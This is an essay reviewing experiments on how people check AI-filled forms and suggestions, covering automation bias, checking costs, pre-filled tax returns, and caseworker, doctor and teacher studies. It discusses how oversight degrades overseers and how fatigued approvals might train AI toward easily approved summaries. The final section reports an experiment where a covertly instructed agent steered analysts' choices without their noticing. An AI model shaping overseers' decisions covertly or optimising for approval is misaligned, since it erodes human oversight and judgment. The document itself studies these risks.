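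Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that observers in the vigilance experiments were looking for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays up until the reader moves on. The $1,840 on Walker's form also stays up until the reader moves on, so the half-hour limit is a poor guide to checking one form. It is probably a better guide to supervising a browser agent as it works.

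Complacency depends more on what else the person has to do. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's joystick task created that situation, and so does a benefits office, where the caseworker may be interviewing Walker and answering the phone while the AI fills in the form. If complacency is the problem, giving the caseworker ten quiet minutes to review the form should help more than warning her about automation bias.

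### The cost of checking

People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that accepting wrong suggestions is often a choice, made by weighing the effort of checking against the gain. Their theory predicts that people will check more when checking becomes easier and when a right answer is worth more to them.

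Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, which took much more effort to solve unaided, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Writing the route out as "left, up, right" worked no better than suggesting an exit alone, presumably because the written route took so much work to follow.

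People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more. In one experiment, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. Since the same people did both halves, this is fairly strong evidence that some of their mistakes came from a lack of effort. In another test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions. This is weaker evidence about checking, because the colour made the error almost obvious.

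The theory also explains why a better AI gets less scrutiny. Suppose that checking a field takes 15 seconds, so a 40-field form takes ten minutes, and that the caseworker catches 60% of errors. If the AI gets 5% of fields wrong, she finds one error for about every eight minutes of checking. If it gets 0.5% wrong, she finds one about every 83 minutes. She may reasonably decide to use that time for another applicant. Whether that is the right choice for the agency depends on how much harm the missed error does.

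The theory predicts that reviewers of Walker's form will catch more swapped digits, which take seconds to check, than household errors, which require a conversation, even if they know that both kinds occur. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

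When there is a backlog, each check delays other cases. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer does best to spend no effort on drafts whose apparent risk of error is below a threshold, which rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. If risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the reviewer lets more of the moderately risky ones through unchecked. Faster form filling could produce such a queue. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency receives three times as many applications and ends up with 50% more harmful approvals, even though better screening halves its error rate.

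The reviewer also rarely bears the full consequences of an error. Walker's household may have to repay an overpayment that the caseworker never hears about. Paying reviewers for accuracy motivates less effort as the AI improves. On a 40-field form from the AI with a 0.5% error rate, a caseworker paid per correct field would earn, on average, 99.5% of the maximum by submitting without looking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this for accuracy-based payment schemes and proposes paying on the basis of audits instead. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, who found that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets better. These results come from theoretical models, and a conscientious caseworker may check carefully for reasons other than money.

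### Bainbridge's ironies

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer keeps her skills but uses them less. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft, argued that automation also erodes skills. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, often including the hardest cases. People then get too little practice to handle those cases well. They find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and new staff who have only watched the machine may never acquire it. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack.

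The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's work. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Requiring a tick beside each field on Walker's form would have the same weakness. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

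Much of this applies to the household-size error. A caseworker who works out every household by hand knows to count Walker's daughter. After two years of accepting the assistant's figure, she may not think to ask. Other parts of the argument apply less well. Bainbridge's operators might have to take over a failing plant within minutes, without an up-to-date picture of what it was doing, whereas a caseworker can put the form aside and look up the rule. Spotting the swapped digits takes hardly any specialised skill, so practice at filling in forms by hand would probably help her little with that error.

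### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that good oversight requires sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and that extended use of AI weakens all three. Agents add to the problem by producing more steps than a person can follow and by repeatedly asking for approval. Approvals from tired people may then become training data, which would teach the AI to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

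The first premise, that oversight needs these abilities, is hard to dispute. There is also reasonable evidence that people who review agents' work take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

The evidence that AI use causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling, reduced critical thinking and, in people who used a chatbot to write essays, reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking a form, and a difference in brain activity during a task does not show that the person has lost the ability to do it. Tiredness and boredom can also make people catch fewer errors without any loss of skill, and may pass after a night's sleep. To separate these effects from lost skill,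 researchers could have some caseworkers complete one form a day by hand for six months while others only review forms, then give both groups the same planted errors when they are rested. If the groups differed in catching errors about household rules but not errors in copied numbers, the result would fit Bainbridge's account well.

Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". One part of it already exists, since Microsoft uses acceptance rates to judge its suggestions. This doesn't show that such figures have made any product's errors harder to notice. The argument for the loop rests mainly on related findings, such as users' preference for AI models that flatter them.

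Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long plan that the user must follow and authorise. This reply is fair for an agent working through dozens of web pages, but less convincing for a completed benefits form, which doesn't change while the person checks it and can be shown beside its sources.

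Their proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned about something similar to planting errors, saying that operators would stop trusting a system if its designers artificially raised its failure rate. Reviewers might keep their trust if they know that errors will be planted and learn afterwards which ones were. Planting errors would also make errors more common, which should by itself raise the catch rate if the low-prevalence effect applies to forms.

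## Experiments on checking values that are already filled in

Survey organisations had to check filled-in values long before AI form fillers existed. For example, one clerk gives an occupation code to a written answer about someone's job, and a second clerk checks the code. Survey researchers call this dependent verification, because the second clerk sees the first clerk's code before deciding. In independent verification, the second clerk codes the job without seeing the first code, and someone compares the two. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, reported that dependent checkers in their experiments missed at least half of the coding errors. People who checked lists of homes did better, adding 81% of the homes missing from the first list. Independent verification misses fewer errors, but it costs more, is harder to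 organise and has errors of its own.

A caseworker who reviews a pre-filled form is doing dependent verification, with software in place of the first clerk. The experiment most similar to her job tested hypotheses drawn from this older research.

### Checking an AI's figures against a table

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020 (its indirect emissions, other than those from the electricity it buys). Participants had to accept the figure or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had written the figures by hand and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with such reports in an earlier study, so they knew which figures were wrong and why.

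The participants were Americans who do paid tasks on the website Prolific. Each checked ten tables, with the rules for a valid figure at the bottom of every screen. Everyone began with the same three tables. The other seven, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one, followed in random order. Only these seven counted towards the results.

The researchers varied three features of the task, each with two versions, and assigned people at random to the eight combinations. Half the participants only had to mark incorrect figures, while the other half also had to type the correct ones. For half, the first three figures were all correct, and for the rest they were all wrong. Half could also win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The first two features each test a principle from Lyberg and colleagues' work on dependent verification, and a survey of attitudes to AI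 tests a third principle.

| Principle | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People try to save mental effort | Typing the correct value after rejecting a figure | Fewer rejections of both wrong and correct figures |
| People rely on shortcuts, such as first impressions | Three correct or three wrong figures at the start | No meaningful difference afterwards |
| Liking or trust can override reasoning | Survey of attitudes to AI, a week before the task | Sceptics caught more errors |
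| People expect a system to behave logically, not randomly | None | None |

The abstract of the 2026 article reports the same main findings as the 2025 preprint by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, but in milder language. The preprint's abstract attributed "dangerous overreliance" to people who favour automation, while the article's reports that they accepted incorrect suggestions more often. The detailed rates come from the preprint.

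### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of the figures with altered digits, such as 523 in the AI's suggestion where the table has 533, an example from teaching slides by the American public opinion researchers' association (AAPOR, 2026). They caught about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or scope. When they had to understand one of the rules to see that a figure was wrong, they caught 31%.

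The rules also led people to reject a correct figure. To accept BlackBerry's figure, participants had to know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it, and the rest wrongly changed it. Accuracy across the three correct figures was about 67%, which implies that participants judged the other two rightly around 90% of the time. So even without a difficult rule, they seem to have rejected about one correct value in ten. At that rate, a caseworker would reject three or four correct values on a 40-field form, which is more than the number of errors most form fillers would make. She would probably do better, because more than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

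These catch rates are rough. The scored tables contained four wrong figures and four types of error, so each type probably appeared on only one table, and an unusually confusing table could have lowered the 31%. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions. Some participants who accepted a figure that broke a rule might have chosen the same figure on their own because they didn't know the rule, which would not be automation bias.

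Walker's form has an error closely matching each type in the experiment. The swapped digits in her income are the type that is easy to catch. Her rent comes from the wrong year, which is like taking a figure from the wrong column, and her household size depends on a rule. A reviewer with the experiment's catch rates would find an average of 1.9 of the three errors. The reviewer would find all three on about one form in five if catching one error didn't make catching another more likely.

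The comparison probably overestimates how well the caseworker would check the rent, because the experiment's participants had the correct year's figure in the same table, whereas she has to open a second lease. For household size, it could overestimate or underestimate her. A trained caseworker should know the rule better than a Prolific worker knows emissions accounting, but the participants had their rules and all the facts in front of them, while nothing on the caseworker's screen mentions the daughter.

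### What happens if copying errors disappear first

Because reviewers catch some types of error much more often than others, a better model could lower the share of errors they catch, though Beck and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors across a batch of forms: 40 altered digits, 40 values from the wrong place and 20 rule errors. At the experiment's rates, a reviewer catches about 70 of them. If a better model makes 90% fewer errors of the first two kinds but just as many rule errors, 28 errors remain and the reviewer catches about 13, or 45%.

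She is as careful as before, but her catch rate has fallen because the errors she was good at finding have mostly gone. This would add to any decline caused by errors becoming rarer. A manager who saw only the two percentages might conclude that she had stopped paying attention. Applicants are still better off, since about 15 errors get through instead of 30, but nearly nine in ten of the errors that get through are now rule errors. The manager would need to count catches separately for each type of error to see why her rate fell.

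The weak point is the assumption that copying errors will disappear first as models improve. That assumption is plausible for a tool that reads clear documents, since a program can compare a number on a form with the number on a payslip. But a language model may also apply the SNAP household rule more accurately than a new caseworker. If the software also included a question about who lived in the flat, a better model might eliminate many household errors too.

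### The effort of making a correction

Participants who had to type the correct value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures. As a result, they accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer correct ones. The published abstract reports only the first of these effects. In the preprint's simple comparison, these participants were slightly more accurate than those without the extra step (68% against 66%), but a regression that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent found no difference.

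In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems to have raised people's threshold for calling a value wrong. This lowers accuracy when four out of seven figures are wrong, but it could reduce the total number of errors on a form where only one value in 50 is wrong.

Form filling nearly always has this extra step of entering a correction. A caseworker can't just mark the income as wrong and submit the form; she has to enter the right figure, like the participants who had to type a value. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. An agency with a large backlog of forms could do this, but it makes little sense for an applicant working alone.

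### Pay, first impressions and attitudes

The bonus made no meaningful difference. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, but the incentives were very different. Here, only the top 10% of participants earned the £0.75 bonus, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, on top of £1.95 for the task, and participants couldn't tell whether they were close to earning it. Beck and colleagues think people may already have been trying their best. More effort also wouldn't have helped someone who didn't understand the emissions rules, so the result is weak evidence about whether pay can improve a check that only requires comparing two numbers.

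Whether the first three figures were wrong or correct made no noticeable difference to how carefully people checked. This is mildly reassuring for form filling, since a caseworker who finds the name, address and date of birth correct won't necessarily stop reading. But each session had only ten tables, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue. The experiment also didn't test people who had watched the same assistant get thousands of addresses right.

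Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. More sceptical people caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also made more wrongful changes. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Only 1,230 participants had completed the attitude survey. The rest performed much like the respondents who were more favourable to AI.

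If the AI is nearly always right, sceptics' extra wrong changes could outweigh the errors they catch, so an agency shouldn't necessarily recruit them. Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of reviewers and warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

The time people spent on a screen would not have helped identify the errors they missed. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong suggestion and 55 on screens with a correct one, and they took about 55 seconds whether or not they judged the suggestion correctly. In the regression, people who spent longest on the whole task caught more errors but also made more wrongful changes.

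### Looking again or typing again

Psychologists have compared two ways of checking typed questionnaire data. In visual checking, a form of dependent checking, a person compares the values on the screen with the paper. In double entry, which is close to independent verification, the person types everything a second time and the computer highlights any mismatch.

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) assigned 195 students to visual checking, double entry or typing the data once. Each student entered 30 sheets. The visual checkers ended up with about 30 times as many errors as the students who used double entry (2,958% more), and did not do significantly better than those who typed the data once. Two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree with each other.

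Those students were checking their own typing, whereas a caseworker checks someone else's work. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, came closer to the caseworker's task by planting errors among 680 values already in a spreadsheet. The 12 students who checked by eye left 12.42 errors on average, and the 19 who retyped the data (double entry) left 0.47. The seven who looked at the screen while someone read the paper sheets aloud left 1.14. With so few people, only the difference between visual checking and double entry was statistically significant. The researchers don't report how many errors they planted, so catch rates can't be calculated.

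The evidence on speed is less consistent. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), some studies found double entry faster than other methods and others found it slower. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues had 412 students check data containing planted errors, and again found double entry substantially more accurate than the alternatives. Whenever double entry failed, the student had made the two entries match each other but not the paper original, which sometimes introduced a new error.

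A form filler could use the same method for the few fields that determine the payment. The caseworker would type Walker's income from the payslip before seeing the assistant's figure, and the software would highlight any difference. Swapped digits would rarely get through. The old rent would get through if she also copied it from the 2025 lease, because the two entries would match. She would have to work out the household size herself instead of looking at a 2 that seems reasonable, which might prompt her to ask who lives in the flat. But the 2019 results suggest that a caseworker in a hurry may respond to a highlighted mismatch by changing her own figure to the assistant's without going back to the payslip.

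### Pre-filled tax returns

Many countries send people tax returns that are already partly complete. The government fills in some lines, and the taxpayer accepts or corrects them before signing, as Ferlazzo (2021) explains in an article for Bucknell University. Checking such a return is closer to what an applicant does with a benefits form than checking an emissions table is. But experiments with these returns are harder to interpret, because a taxpayer who leaves a low income figure alone may have missed the error or may have noticed it and left it because it helps them.

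*Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017) reports an experiment in which 554 British taxpayers completed a return for an invented person with two self-employment incomes, some rent from a flat and some expenses. Participants kept the invented person's income, converted into pounds, after 40% tax and any fines. They faced at most a 10% chance of an audit and could gain up to £13.56 by cheating. The experiment varied whether the self-employment income field was blank, correct, too high because the tax office had counted one income twice, or too low because it had missed one.

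Three other groups also saw the figure that was too low. The first had to tick a box to unlock the field before changing it. The second always saw a message saying that most people in their circumstances enter more than 40,000, and that lower amounts are more likely to lead to an audit. The third saw this message only if they filed a figure below 40,000. The percentages in the table are derived from the study's regression results, and the amounts are in the experiment's own currency, in which 1,000 units were worth 50 pence.

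| Income field | Reported all verifiable amounts correctly | Average taxable amount declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct | 73% | 61,936 |
| Too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low and locked | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, message always shown | 46% | 52,190 |
| Too low, message after a low entry | 57% | 55,660 |

Pre-filling a field with a correct figure raised the share of right answers in that field from 75% to 99%. The share of people whose whole return was right didn't rise significantly, because those who wanted to cheat could do so in the other fields.

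The figure that was too high gives the best evidence of missed errors, because nobody gained by accepting it. About a third of the group, 28 people, left it unchanged and overpaid. By the experiment's tax and exchange rates, the mistake cost each of them about £5, when average earnings were around £30. The form listed the amounts behind the total, and one appeared twice. Some of the 28 may have assumed that the tax office was right, but they had the correct amounts in their instructions.

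When the pre-filled figure was too low, 43 people under-reported. Fifteen of them left it unchanged and filled in everything else honestly, so they may have missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. The other 28 acted more deliberately, such as by changing the figure to another wrong one or cheating elsewhere on the form. Counting all 43 as missed errors would badly overstate how poorly people check. Fonseca and Grimshaw also cite research on omission, which finds that people are more willing to leave a false statement uncorrected than to make one.

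Locking the field slowed honest participants by 56 seconds and lowered the share of correct returns from 46% to 30%. An agency might lock the values an AI fills in to stop applicants from tampering with them, but this would also make mistakes harder to correct.

The permanent message had no detectable effect on what people declared, although honest participants took over 90 seconds longer. When the same message appeared in response to a low entry, it significantly raised the average amount declared, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of the blank form. The share of correct returns also rose, but not significantly. The message also mentioned audits, so it may have frightened people who had already seen the error into correcting it, instead of helping others to find it. To write it, the researchers had to choose a threshold between the wrong figure and the right one, which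 a real tax office could do only if it already roughly knew the person's income.

Asking people to confirm each figure has a similar limitation. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* (2020), the Dutch researchers Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues found that people reported most accurately on correctly pre-filled returns, followed by blank returns, returns pre-filled with liabilities that were too high, and returns pre-filled with liabilities that were too low. Having to confirm that each amount was accurate helped only when the amounts were too high. If confirming had simply made people read more carefully, it should have helped with both kinds of error, so some people probably saw errors in their favour and confirmed them anyway.

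A caseworker has no such motive when she checks Walker's income, so the low-figure results probably overstate how often she would let an error stand. They may better describe an applicant reviewing her own form. The $1,840 on Walker's form is higher than her real wage and would probably reduce her benefit, so she has a reason to correct it. She has less reason to mention the daughter's earnings if the form leaves them out, because the household may then look poorer than it is.

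Those earnings belong in a field that the assistant left blank, and pre-filling seems to affect blank fields too. Kotakorpi and Laamanen, in *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, studied Finland's introduction of partly pre-filled returns. People who received one claimed more of the deductions that the tax office had filled in and fewer of those it had left blank. They also reported less income of the kind they had to enter themselves. The study had no audits showing what people earned, so some of the missing entries may have been oversights and others evasion.

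*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) reports two American online experiments on income that leaves no paper trail, such as cash tips. Compared with people who completed the whole return themselves, those given a pre-filled return complied less when it left this income out and more when it included an estimate. An assistant that has no figure for the daughter's earnings shouldn't invent one, but it could ask whether any other adult in the household has a job. Walker would then have to give a false answer to leave the earnings out.

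## Experiments with professionals who review AI suggestions

The people who checked emissions figures and tax returns were mostly paid volunteers, and those who checked typed questionnaires were students. In experiments with caseworkers, doctors and teachers, the professionals often give up a right answer when the AI suggests a wrong one, even though they know the work. They also reject a good deal of correct advice.

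### What a wrong suggestion costs

The experiment closest to Walker's case involved 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because they covered the kinds of mistake that auditors find in real SNAP cases.

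The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question in advance instead of using a live chatbot, so they could set how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45.

Caseworkers who answered without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. Guessing would have yielded 20–25%. To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion.

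| Questions | Right when alone | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the chatbot accuracy at which suggestions would neither help nor harm, assuming that caseworkers treat a suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is. This is roughly what happened, since they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often.

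Caseworkers alone did no better than guessing on the hard questions, so even a poor chatbot would help them there. To help on the easy questions, a chatbot would have to be right more than 80% of the time. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time at every level of difficulty would therefore raise a team's average score but lower its score on the easy questions it could already answer.

Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall on easy questions as about two-thirds, but a fall from 75% to 30% is closer to three-fifths. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The similar fall on the 11 medium questions makes the direction more certain. The household size on Walker's form carries the same risk.

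Doctors in Pakistan showed a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

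The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives its aim as measuring automation bias. But no group of doctors worked without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, which half the doctors didn't get. In the caseworker experiment, which did measure unaided work, the benefit was the larger part. Caseworkers got 73% right with a correct suggestion and 19% with a wrong one, a gap of 54 points. On their own they got 38% right, so wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 19 points and correct ones raised it by about 35.

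Errors were also far more common in the Pakistani trial, as in the emissions experiment, than they would be with a good form filler. (Researchers later tested a nudge against the same bias with 72 AI-trained doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

### The underreliance plateau

Nineteen of the caseworkers had a chatbot that was always right, and could have scored 100% by copying it. Another 32 had one that made one or two mistakes. These 51 caseworkers averaged 76%, at least 20 points below what they would have scored by copying.

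Caseworkers' scores rose in step with the chatbot's accuracy until it reached about 80%, then began to lag, and fell well behind it above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It is the opposite of automation bias, since the reviewer gives a suggestion less weight than the evidence warrants. On a form, such a reviewer would wrongly change correct entries rather than miss errors.

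This is clearest on the hard questions. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct got 65% of these right, so they rejected about a third of its suggestions. Caseworkers who worked alone got 22% right, which suggests that the judgment the first group trusted over the chatbot was, on average, no better than guessing.

The participants trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Anyone who accepts a roughly fixed share of suggestions, with little idea which are right, will accept many wrong ones when the chatbot is poor and reject many right ones when it is excellent.

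In signal detection terms, these caseworkers had low sensitivity, meaning they were poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Making them more skeptical would mostly have led them to accept fewer incorrect suggestions but reject more correct ones. Warning people that the AI can be wrong could therefore backfire, and Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings might also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. They suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that caseworkers can check the rule themselves, or telling users how accurate the chatbot is overall.

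The gap between caseworkers and the best chatbots is large and is based on 51 people, but it is less certain that caseworkers' scores level off as chatbots improve. Average scores rose from 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate to 73% with those that were 80–93% accurate, and then only to 76% with the best. But the middle group had just 17 caseworkers, and a few unusually good ones could make the curve look flatter than it is. A gap would also open without any levelling off, because someone who accepts about 70% of suggestions gains less than one point for each point the chatbot gains.

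Radiologists seem to have a similar problem. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, which can make agreement between the two look more reassuring than it is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports the same underweighting in an online fact-checking task and attributes it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though they gave its predictions too little weight.

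The caseworker test differed from form filling in ways that could affect the results. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker at her desk can open the policy manual. Only 4% of participants were very familiar with the material, and 37% failed a difficult attention check, although those who failed did not score significantly lower. The suggestion appeared beside the question, and the caseworker still had to choose an answer. If the software had selected the answer in advance, caseworkers would probably have accepted more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, which would shrink the plateau and make wrong suggestions more harmful.

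Nava's chatbot, built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, which is roughly the accuracy at which the lag begins. Improving the chatbot may therefore achieve less than its developers hope, unless caseworkers also get better at recognising a correct answer. Suggestions also saved caseworkers almost no time, as the median answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

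### Corrections that leave the error in place

A reviewer can improve a paragraph and still miss an error in it, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by an AI. The doctors worked at 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

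Another summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), reports that each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65–75%). Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, so roughly three doctors in ten must have changed something in a faulty draft and sent the error anyway. Someone checking the records later would see these edits and might take them as a sign of careful review.

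Three quarters of the doctors judged the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental work. But Biro and colleagues did not randomly assign any doctors to write replies from scratch. Busy doctors also leave things out of their own messages, so without that comparison it is impossible to know whether the drafts made the replies worse. The low catch rate is also based on only four errors, and a different four might have produced a very different rate.

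Reviewers do much better on some other medical texts. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that a doctor who has just dictated a note remembers what she said, so she notices a garbled drug name. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. The blank field for the daughter's earnings poses the same problem.

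### How much of the problem is due to AI

A professional who accepts a bad draft from an AI might also have accepted it from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work scored 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair score. The researchers randomised whether the score was attributed to a colleague or an AI, and whether it was too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2).

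When the score was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers and regions, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. Teachers thus corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought it came from an AI. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

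So the label matters, but it accounts for a small part of the failure. The suggested 5 was three points too low, and teachers corrected only about half of that error on average, even when the score came from a colleague. The average doesn't show whether most teachers corrected half the error or half of them corrected none of it. A caseworker might be nearly as likely to accept the $1,840 from a trainee as from the assistant. But the experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a score, so some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers who thought four right answers out of five deserved less than an 8.

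Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect in the harsh case largely to a belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. They asked about competence after the teachers had chosen a mark, so the teachers may have answered partly to justify their choice. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even in the harsh case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

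The experiment's main strength is that the information needed to correct the score was on the screen, so a lack of information can't explain the result. Its main limit is that no teacher saw a correct AI score, so it can't show whether those who corrected the AI more firmly would also have changed correct scores.

### Choices with no wrong answer

Some fields on a form have no single correct value. If Walker's hours varied from month to month, the caseworker might have to choose between her latest monthly pay and an average over several months, and could have good reasons for either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) set out to examine the assumption that when an AI does the routine work, such decisions are left to the expert.

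*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. The practitioners worked with Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative and recommend whether its board should expand or close an advice service for farmers. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

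The analysts had to make four choices on the way, which 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists:

- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time or compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments;
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on all members;
- whether to give large farms more weight.

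Both options were defensible each time, but each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided which option an AI agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. They agreed with the agent 86% of the time, whereas someone who ignored it would have agreed half the time, whatever their own preferences.

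Even among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than analysts whose agent agreed with them.

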